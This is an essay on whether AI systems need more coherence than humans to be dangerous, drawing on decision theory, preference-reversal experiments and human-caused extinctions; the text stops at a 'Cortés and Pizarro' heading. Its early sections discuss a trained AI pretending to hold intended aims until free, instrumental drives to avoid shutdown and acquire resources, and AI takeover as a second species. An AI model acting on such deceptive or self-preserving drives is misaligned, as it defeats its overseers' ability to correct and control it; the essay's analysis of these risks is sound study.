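# What incoherent but powerful humans show about whether AI coherence matters

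## What is the argument from incoherent humans, and what does coherence mean?

Humans are inconsistent in what they want, yet they have more power over the Earth than any other species. Some people conclude from this that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be dangerous without being any more consistent than a person. This is the argument from incoherent humans. It matters because much of the worry about AI, and some of the reassurance, depends on how single-minded a machine would have to be to do great harm.

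The inconsistency in question is ordinary. People start a diet on Monday and break it on Wednesday. They regret the loss of wildlife but buy the things that cause it. Their governments are not obviously more consistent. In 1973 the United States made it illegal to harm or kill species on a protected list, and in 1978 it set up a committee of senior officials to grant exceptions. *Meet the 'God Squad,' the Powerful Endangered Species Panel* (Greene, 2026) recounts that in 1979 the committee refused an exception for the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress, which had written the law and created the committee, then let the dam go ahead.

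On 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time since 1992 and voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the law. Only about 50 Rice's whales remain, and they live nowhere else. The administration had itself noted that drilling there was likely to jeopardise the whale's survival, and the meeting lasted around 15 minutes, according to *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (The Lens). The day before, a federal judge had struck down earlier attempts to weaken the rules on endangered species, according to *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026). It would be hard to describe this record as the pursuit of one fixed goal, but the whale's future still depends on it.

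### Why AI researchers care

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better, rather than writing its aims into it directly. Training checks what the system does, so a system could do the right things in training while having picked up an aim its developers never intended. Researchers call the difficulty of preventing this the inner alignment problem. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes two ways this could happen. First, a finite set of training examples leaves some gap between what the developers meant and what the system learned. Second, training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended aims until it is free to follow its own.

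But an AI with an unintended aim would cause a catastrophe only if it pursued that aim competently and persistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the usual story of an AI seizing power assumes the AI remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had earlier coined the word "supercoherent" for an agent much more coherent than any human or human institution. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that very intelligent machines would be supercoherent, partly because people in a small survey had ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent. On this view, an advanced AI would more likely be a "hot mess", and its failures would look like industrial accidents. The argument from incoherent humans is a reply to this reassuring view.

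### Four kinds of coherence

An agent is coherent to the degree that its choices and actions serve one consistent set of aims. This definition covers at least four properties, so two people arguing about whether AI will be coherent can easily have different ones in mind.

Decision theorists mostly study *choice consistency*. An agent's choices are consistent when they contain no cycles or reversals, so that all of them could come from one ranking of the options. For example, a shopper who takes apples over pears, pears over plums, and apples over plums is consistent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker whose preferences are inconsistent. She prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference, and she cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the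 difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. Each preference is reasonable enough by itself, but together they form a cycle.

*Consistency across situations* means pursuing the same aims whatever the setting, company or wording. A nurse who is as careful on a quiet night shift as during an inspection is consistent in this sense, while a manager who is patient with customers but short with staff is not, at least about patience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats this kind of incoherence as normal for evolved creatures: people have several values, and different circumstances trigger different ones, so people routinely pursue conflicting aims from one situation to the next.

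*Stability over time* is keeping the same aims from one day or year to the next. Someone who at twenty wants to keep the family farm going, and still wants that at sixty, has it. *Execution coherence* is carrying out a plan without abandoning or undermining it. Someone who decides to repaint the kitchen has it if they finish the job, but not if they stop after two walls.

A person can have one of these kinds of coherence and lack another. A smoker who has sincerely wanted to quit for thirty years has a stable aim but keeps failing to act on it. An enthusiast may build a boat one year and learn Portuguese the next, finishing each project but soon losing interest in it. The coffee drinker with circular preferences about sugar may run a hospital very well. A con artist may be tender at home and merciless at work, and so lack consistency across situations, yet keep the same ambitions for decades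 and see every swindle through. This last case suggests why we can't infer much about how much harm people can do just from knowing that they are "incoherent".

### Utility maximisers and money pumps

The standard model of a perfectly coherent agent is the utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores highest on one fixed scale of value, given its beliefs. When the outcome is uncertain, an action's score is its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This is the sum of *p(o)* × *u(o)* over all possible outcomes, where *p(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* given the action and *u(o)* is the value the agent places on that outcome.

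Suppose a walker values a dry walk at 10 and a soaking at 0, and carrying an umbrella subtracts 2. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while taking it has a value of 8. A utility maximiser takes the umbrella, and would do so whenever the numbers were the same, regardless of who was watching or how tired it was. No person is this consistent, and no machine could quite be either, since, as Grace notes, the full calculation is computationally intractable. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward goals without being utility maximisers.

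The best-known reason to think that an agent ought to resemble a maximiser is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an inconsistent agent, that leaves it poorer for certain. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* gives the usual form. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with C and pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The same piece objects that the pump needs a price low enough for the agent to still want each swap, and that such a price need not exist.

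A more familiar objection, which works against the simple pump, is that the agent would see what was coming. An agent that knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the last. If it accepts A, it will then pay to get C, so accepting A means ending up with C and less money. It prefers B to that, so it buys B, refuses to swap it for A, and stops.

Gustafsson grants this and builds a money pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent starts with A. The trader offers to end the dealing and let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. At the last offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. Knowing this, it would take B at the middle offer, since it prefers B to C. Refusing the fee therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus the fee to B. So it pays to keep something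 it already had, because it foresees which later trades it would accept.

All this concerns only choice consistency, not the other items in the list above. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout, so his argument does not cover changes of mind. An agent with perfectly orderly preferences might also never finish the kitchen. Whether real people meet many traders of this sort is a separate, empirical question.

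### Instrumental convergence

A powerful maximiser could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued from microeconomics that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve its efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody would have to program these drives in. For example, a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the thesis in general form. His list, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces, also includes better technology and improvements to the agent's own thinking.

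Grace gives an example of how this produces conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, because everything could be a red cube, but they compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

An agent can have a reason to seek power without being willing to do anything to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people pursue money, but many fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few try to gain permanent control over humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim that agents have reason to seek power and finds at least some truth in it. But Tarsney warns that it may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. It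 is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

A utility maximiser would take any opportunity for gain that its scale of value favoured. On Grace's account, a less coherent system can tend to bring about some result across many circumstances and still pass up an excellent chance to do so. So as coherence falls, the fact that an action would help a system becomes weaker evidence that the system will take it. How much weaker is unclear, especially since people have no single scale of value and still accumulate resources and defend their lives. Grace thinks that people are already enough like maximisers "to be alarming".

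### The argument, step by step

The argument mostly appears as a sentence or two in reply to somebody else. One commenter, in the online discussion *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, agreed that humans sabotage themselves and answered that they still control the Earth, and that the fate of gorillas is in their hands. In another discussion, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter wrote that a second species would not have to be supercoherent to kill us or confine us: "human levels of coherence will do fine for that." Set out in full, the reasoning is something like this:

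1. People are incoherent.
2. People are nonetheless powerful, and dangerous to weaker species.
3. Their power did not wait for greater coherence.
4. Advanced AI is like people in the relevant respects.
5. So modest coherence, about as much as people have, is enough to make an advanced AI dangerous.

The phrase "second species" comes from a wider analogy. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith writes that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. Carlsmith adds that the argument is very far from airtight. The argument from incoherent humans uses the same analogy and adds that the AIs' goals need not be more coherent than ours.

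Some of Sohl-Dickstein's critics deny that AI will remain incoherent, arguing that training a system to do useful work also trains it to be coherent. Someone who relies on premises 1 to 5 doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the conclusion is supposed to hold even if Sohl-Dickstein is right.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. It rules out the view that people, though still incoherent, became dangerous only to the extent that they became more coherent. This is a claim about history, so evidence could count against it.

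Premise 4 extends the conclusion from humans to AIs, and its meaning depends mostly on what counts as "relevant". An AI presumably has to resemble humans in whatever let them become so powerful despite their incoherence, but not in things like diet or upbringing. The premise leaves that relevant trait unspecified.

The word "dangerous" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. A longer comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* rewrites Sohl-Dickstein's case as a reassurance to amoebas that they have nothing to fear from humans, because humans are much less coherent than amoebas. Yet people constantly destroy amoebas without noticing, by pouring bleach down the drain. This harm is a side effect, as it would be for the Rice's whale, since the committee wanted oil and was not trying to harm whales. An AI that deliberately took control from people who were trying to stop it, and kept control,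 would be dangerous in another way, and would presumably need more stability over time and more execution coherence than pouring bleach does. The five steps leave unclear which danger is meant and which kind of coherence may be modest.

### Two replies

One reply is that people's coherence comes from external supports, meaning things outside an individual mind that hold behaviour to a goal. Without these supports people forget, drift and give in, but they usually have some. A dieter has a weekly weigh-in, and a student has a deadline. A drilling company has contracts, budgets and a legal department, which keep it pursuing a lease long after individual employees lose interest.

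Under this reply, premise 1 is true of people on their own, but premise 3 is wrong. If people gained power as they acquired laws, records and organisations, and if these made their conduct more coherent, then they did not become powerful until they were more coherent, even though the coherence lay in these supports rather than in their heads. Premise 4 is then also in doubt, since an AI might lack such supports. But it might equally have better ones, so the reply does not by itself show that AI is safer than the argument suggests.

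The other reply is about power and does not depend on coherence. No member of the committee that voted on the Gulf could have found the oil or built a rig. AI Impacts lists, among objections to the second-species argument, the point that human dominance plausibly comes from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts, rather than from the cognitive abilities of individuals. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, worked on it. Such a project draws heavily on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that generations have improved beyond what one person could invent.

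This reply is an objection to how premise 2 uses the word "people". The word refers to incoherent individuals in premise 1 but to powerful societies in premise 2. If no single agent is both as incoherent as a person and as powerful as humanity, then the human case does not show that incoherence and power go together in one mind, and premise 4 would have to compare an AI with a whole society. Grace does not think this settles the matter in humans' favour. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another, though she expects their power to depend also on what rights and positions people give them.

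## How inconsistent are people's choices and aims?

The argument's first premise, that people are incoherent, is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Since about 1970, psychologists have known how to get most students in a group to contradict themselves within an afternoon. It is harder to tell how much these contradictions matter outside the laboratory, or whether they come from muddled preferences or just from carelessness and changing circumstances.

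### Preference reversals

A safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a single ranking of the bets would ask more for the one they had picked. But every time they had picked the safe bet, 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked a higher price for the long shot.

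The students rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not, so indifference between the bets does not explain the reversals. Carelessness does not explain them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes slipped in reporting it. The model's best fit required reversals in both directions to be equally common, but students picked the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent.

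One explanation is that people judge a bet differently depending on the question they are asked. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downwards for the odds, usually by too little, so they overprice long shots. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. When other students named the most they would pay to play a bet, instead of the least they would accept for it, they no longer overpriced the long shots and reversals became less common.

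None of these students played for real money, but 14 others did in a further experiment, with a roulette wheel, careful instructions and two chances to reconsider each answer. Six of them still priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. He had also priced the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550 points, and the safe bet at 400 each time. Someone who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then be 150 points down and own neither bet.

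The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused. So most of them treated the reversal as a mistake once they saw it. One participant conceded that his two ways of judging bets were inconsistent but said that "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough. I wouldn't change them."

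Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals still appeared, and even seemed more common when real money was at stake, although later work has questioned whether real money has that effect. Some auctions make the reversals smaller.

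These results are impressive, but the experimenters chose the bets to produce them. The 73 per cent figure is for pairs of options that make people's two methods of judgement disagree as much as possible, and the two methods presumably disagree less over most pairs of options in ordinary life.

### Framing

Wording alone can also reverse a preference. In the best-known example, officials expect a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. The first will save 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first. Another version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will. Most people who read this version prefer the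 second.

Different people usually answer the two versions, so the experiment does not show that any individual is inconsistent. But if the two groups are alike, many of those who chose the certain programme would have gambled had they read the other description. The options are identical, so those people would be choosing inconsistently across situations that differ by only a few words.

### Do people's preferences run in circles?

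In both cases, the question changes between answers. A stricter test is to keep the question the same and look for preference cycles that a money pump exploits. Decision theorists call preferences without cycles transitive. For decades, researchers cited a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky as proof that people's preferences are sometimes intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that neither this experiment nor its many successors had shown that people's preferences run in cycles. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place nearer to her classroom. As a result, she picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the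 time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is consistent each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices from different days.

Their test therefore asks whether a person's choices could all have come from orderly rankings, if the person may use a different ranking each time. For any three options the choices must satisfy

*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1,

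where *P* is the proportion of times the person makes that choice. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Now take a colleague who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. He seems more orderly than she does, but he fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. On at least 80 per cent of occasions he must rank A above B and B above C, so he ought to pick A over C at least that often.

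Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets from earlier studies. Only four failed by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. They also reanalysed Tversky's main experiment. Tversky had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and even among these only one clearly failed. They then ran their own version with 18 students, without selecting for cycles. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 repetitions of every pair of gambles in three different sets. One student failed the test, on two of the three sets.

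This is strong evidence against widespread cycles, but weaker evidence that people are coherent. The test lets a person switch rankings from one choice to the next as often as they like. Someone who settled every choice by tossing a coin would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. So the result preserves transitivity by allowing what people want to vary from moment to moment. That may be enough for an economist who needs a utility function, but if the question is whether people pursue one consistent set of aims, it mostly redescribes their inconsistency as changing preferences instead of cycles.

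Other researchers also dispute the result itself. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to the assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking for every choice, independently of the last. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles where they seemed most likely, using sets of three lotteries in which the first usually pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, a random draw from the numbers 2, 4 and 9 beats a draw from 1, 6 and 8 five times in nine. A draw from 1, 6 and 8 beats one from 3, 5 and 7 equally often, and a draw from 3, 5 and 7 beats one from 2, 4 and 9 equally often. Someone who always chose the likelier winner would therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles that transitive preferences with random variation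 could not explain. However, once the analysis allows for mistakes, convincing cycles remain in only three of their 11 sets of lotteries, and these run in the opposite direction from the cycles that choosing the likelier winner would produce.

The most useful attempt to separate cycles from noise relies on how long people take to decide. People answer faster and more reliably when they like one option much better than the other, so response times give information about the strength of a preference that choices alone do not. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses them to identify cycles that no combination of transitive preferences and error could produce, even if the preferences kept changing. Of the cycles the method could classify, 19 per cent in one dataset and 14 per cent in another were genuine.

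Many of these cycles had the same structure as the coffee drinker's preferences about sugar. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning. But when they had to choose between the first and last gambles in the chain, they took the first, which had the biggest prize and the worst odds. So people have some circular preferences, but most apparent cycles have another explanation.

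### Putting a number on inconsistency

Economists can use people's purchases both to find contradictions in their preferences and to measure how serious those contradictions are. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper buys two apples and four loaves for 10. Four apples and two loaves would have cost only 8, so she seems to prefer the basket with more bread. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two loaves for 10, when the first basket would have cost 8. She bought more of the more expensive food both times, and each purchase reveals a preference that the other contradicts.

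The usual measure is Afriat's index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI. A purchase counts as evidence of a preference only if the other basket would have been affordable with some fraction *e* of the money spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the data contain no contradictions. When *e* is 0.9, the shopper has a notional budget of 9 each week and the other basket still costs 8, so the contradiction remains. It disappears when *e* falls to 0.8, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

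*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed a measure closer to the money pump. A trader who knew the shopper's habits could buy each basket in the week when it cost 8 and sell it to her in the week when she would pay 10. The trader would make 4 from the 20 she spends, so her money pump index is 20 per cent.

The two measures agree here but can differ, because Afriat's index depends only on the part of a contradiction that is easiest to break. If the rejected basket had cost 9.90 in the first week, shrinking the budget by 1 per cent would break the contradiction, and the index would be 0.99. The trader could still make 2.10. Echenique and colleagues construct a longer cycle in which Afriat's index is a perfect 1 even though the pump can take nearly everything the shopper spends. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes other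 measures, such as counting the violations or finding the largest set of choices that fit together. Dembo found that three of the most common indices, including Afriat's, lack basic statistical robustness. A score of 0.95 is therefore better read as a rough indication of rationality than as a precise measurement.

Most tests of this kind, in experiments and surveys, have found relatively few violations, partly because many of them could hardly have found any. If a household's income rises a lot while prices barely move, the new budget covers everything the old one did, and no pattern of spending can produce a contradiction.

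Echenique and colleagues had better data, covering two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households in an American city from 1991 to 1993. They grouped the food purchases into 26 four-week periods and compared every pair of periods. About 80 per cent of households contradicted themselves at least once, but the typical household among these did so in only two of the 325 comparisons. The median money pump index was about 6 per cent of spending on food, or roughly $13 a month for an average household. The median Afriat's index was about 0.98. Violations were more severe among poorer, older and less educated households.

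No trader was taking this money, so the 6 per cent measures how exposed the households were, not what they lost. It may also be too high, because the researchers knew the shelf price but often not whether a household could have used a coupon. They found that errors of this size could account for all the violations. However, their test is lenient by design. They also simulated households that divided their budgets at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated the rules, far fewer than among the real households. A small number of violations therefore does not show that somebody is shopping with a purpose.

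### Error, situation and conflict

These findings mix together at least three patterns, and each one leaves a person with a different ability to pursue an aim.

*Random error* is variation with no direction, as when someone faces the same two options twice and gives different answers for no particular reason. This is very common. Regenwetter and colleagues describe one attempt to explain cycles in choices between gambles as mere mistakes, which needed error rates of more than 25 per cent. Moral choices seem similar. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* found that the answers of all 28 participants fitted a single transitive ranking with noise added, but the fit became poor when the model allowed only small amounts of noise. People are thus far from consistent on any one close decision. Over many decisions, however, errors in different directions tend to cancel out, so a person who errs at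 random still has an aim and moves towards it on average. The grocery data suggest that the total cost of these errors is modest.

*Aims tied to situations* produce inconsistency that an observer could predict. The adviser's choices look circular until one knows what day it is. Preference reversals and framing effects are also examples. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students picked the long shot only about half the time when choosing, but put the higher price on it in 88 per cent of cases. Most people are very inconsistent in tasks built to expose this pattern, but it is harder to find in supermarket purchases. Echenique and colleagues looked for it by comparing purchases of ice cream with those of all other food. They reasoned that if a household's tastes changed with the seasons, its money pump index would be larger when summer was compared with other times of year. The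 index was 1.5 per cent between summer and winter, and 2.2 per cent between winter and spring, when tastes for ice cream should differ less. Shops often cut prices when demand is highest, which might hide a real change in taste. But if people's aims do vary between shopping trips, the effect on their grocery spending seems to be small.

*Standing conflict between drives* is different because the person has both aims at once, and satisfying one defeats the other. The person may understand the problem and plan for it, like someone who puts the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom because they expect to want to stay in bed.

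Economists have best formalised present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available immediately. In a simple model, a person multiplies the value of anything that comes later than today by a fixed fraction, say 0.8. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, they compare 80 with 88 and decide to wait. On the thirtieth day they compare 100 with 88 and take the $100, although only the closeness of the offer has changed. A person who discounted each day of delay by the same proportion would not switch. This model covers the broken diet and the unfinished kitchen, so it bears on execution coherence more directly than any experiment with gambles.

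Afriat's index can't measure how far people are from consistency in this sense. A smoker might spend a fixed share of her income on cigarettes and a fixed share on nicotine gum every week, whatever they cost. A single utility function would account for all her purchases, so she would score a perfect 1 even though she is spending money on both smoking and trying to quit.

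## How did inconsistent humans displace other species and reshape the planet?

The argument's second premise, that people are powerful and dangerous to weaker species, is hardly in doubt. It is less clear how much of this power depended on people pursuing goals coherently. If a species died out because many generations of people hunted it for food, that is evidence that power can be destructive without much coherence, whereas an empire's fall to a planned campaign suggests that coherence contributed.

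### How large the human share is

Mass is a crude measure of dominance, but it allows comparisons between very different animals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all living people weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, or 3 kilograms per person, which is about as much as the world's dogs weigh. Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts people at 36 per cent of all mammal mass, livestock and pets at 59 per cent, and wild mammals at 5 per cent.

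The figures for wild animals are uncertain because the researchers had global population counts for only about 6 per cent of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest. Critics proposed another method, which gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten species accounted for about 85 per cent of that figure, and that the method implied unreasonably large populations. The ranking is the same whoever is right. Even at the top of the ranges in the 2023 estimate, wild mammals would weigh 118 million tonnes, less than an eighth of the weight of people and livestock.

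Most of this imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a later study led by Greenspoon, estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domesticated mammals together, at roughly 200 million tonnes each. Wild mammals have since lost more than half of that, while people and their animals have grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. People and their animals gained far more than wild mammals lost because, as Our World in Data explains, people used fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops to feed far more mammals than the land had supported before. Comparisons with the world before humans are less reliable. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that a popular claim, that humans have multiplied the mass of large land mammals more than fourfold, depends on a very uncertain estimate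 of how many there were originally.

The things people build weigh far more than the people do. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of all the solid objects that people have made and still use with the mass of all living things, excluding their water. In 1900 the objects weighed 3 per cent as much as the living things. Their mass then doubled about every 20 years and equalled that of living things in 2020, give or take six years, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel. With water included, the objects should outweigh living things in the 2030s.

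Nobody chose any of these totals. No government or company set out to outweigh the world's trees, although buildings and roads now do.

### The large animals

People began to destroy other species long before they had farms or cities. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the loss of large land animals, or megafauna, over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. The Americas lost their mammoths, ground sloths and horses. Australia lost every land species of 50 kilograms or more, including several giant relatives of the wombat. Small animals and plants were almost unharmed.

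The extinctions followed the spread of modern humans. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and those on Madagascar and New Zealand happened within about the last thousand years. Where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of modern humans. The losses were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside human ancestors and may have adapted to them. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, found a similar pattern when they compared extinctions country by country.

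The main rival explanation is climate. The climate swung violently between warm and cold during this period, but it had also done so in many earlier periods without killing off large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years before they vanished. Researchers can also track large herbivores through the spores of fungi that grow on dung. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the sudden cold spell that some people blame for the extinctions. In Australia, they declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. The decline did coincide with a change in climate in south-eastern Brazil and at one site in the Andes, but Svenning and colleagues argue that the animals had already survived many changes at least as severe.

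The matter is not settled, and archaeologists have yet to find a kill site in Australia or New Guinea.

 

Critics of the hunting explanation have complained that its best-known defender treated the shortage of kill sites as something his theory predicted, which would make the theory hard to disprove. The review is more careful, accepting that people caused the extinctions but rejecting the "blitzkrieg" version, in which hunters quickly wiped out a continent's large animals as they spread across it. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. In Australia, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 fossil dates to estimate that the megafauna disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived.

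Even light hunting can slowly drive large animals extinct, because they breed slowly. In 2001 John Alroy simulated North America at the end of the last ice age, assuming that the human population grew slowly and hunted little. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, the simulation still gave the correct fate for 32 of 41 species. If a mammoth population can grow by 3 per cent a year and hunters kill 3.5 per cent, it falls by only 14 per cent over 30 years, which people without written records could easily miss. But half the mammoths are gone after about 140 years, and 99 per cent after about 920. A predator that ate only mammoths would have declined with them, but people could live on other food and still kill a mammoth when they met one.

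Gallessich (2001) reports in *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* that Alroy thought the hunters did not understand what was happening, because the extinctions took about a thousand years. *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill* reaches a similar conclusion about *Diprotodon*, the largest known marsupial. If every ten people killed one or two young animals a year, the species would have died out within centuries, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

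Humans could exterminate mammoths without ever planning to. Each kill took skill, cooperation and a plan that held together for perhaps a few days, and the hunting continued because hungry people in every generation wanted meat. More stable goals might even have saved the mammoths, if the hunters had noticed the decline and kept trying to preserve some to hunt in future.

These extinctions are also good evidence for the argument's third premise, that humans became powerful without first becoming more coherent. Most happened thousands of years before writing, written laws or states, so none of these can explain the extinctions. Those developments could help explain the concrete and the cattle, most of which date from the last two centuries.

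### The Neanderthals

People who argue that incoherent humans are dangerous sometimes count the Neanderthals among our victims. They lived in Europe and western Asia and had disappeared by about 38,000 years ago, after sharing parts of the region with modern humans for perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years. Most explanations for their disappearance involve either the environment or some advantage modern humans had, such as language, better tools or a broader diet.

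*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) showed that neither is necessary. In its simulation, the two species are equally capable. Europe and the Levant have room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at the start, while Africa is full of modern humans. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band, occasionally one from Africa, takes its territory.

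Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. The descendants of a newly settled band of modern humans have only about a one in 100 chance of eventually holding every territory. But more bands keep coming, and the Neanderthals cannot return once their last band is gone. If each new band's descendants either die out or take over before the next band settles, the chance that at least one band's descendants have taken over is about 63 per cent after 100 settlements and 95 per cent after 300.

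The simulated replacement also takes a plausible length of time. For 100 bands of 50 people and 12,000 years of coexistence, Kolodny and Feldman would reject their model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

One-way migration out of Africa guarantees that modern humans win, so another version of the simulation also let Neanderthals move into Africa. Africa had ten times as many bands, and Neanderthals migrated at ten times the rate, so equal numbers of migrants left in each direction. The Neanderthals still won only about a tenth of the time, and they needed 100 times the modern human migration rate to have an even chance. The simulation therefore explains the replacement by population size, where other accounts cite superior ability, but it does not explain why Africa had more people.

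Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a null hypothesis, a baseline for testing other explanations. They do not claim that the two species were equally capable. They also leave out interbreeding, although many living people carry Neanderthal DNA. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explains the disappearance mainly through interbreeding. In its model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities until little distinctively Neanderthal ancestry remains.

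The Neanderthals are therefore a weak example in arguments about coherence. If migration and chance were enough to replace them, modern humans needed no common aim and no plan beyond keeping their own bands alive. But in that case, the replacement is not good evidence that modern humans were more powerful either.

### Cortés and Pizarro

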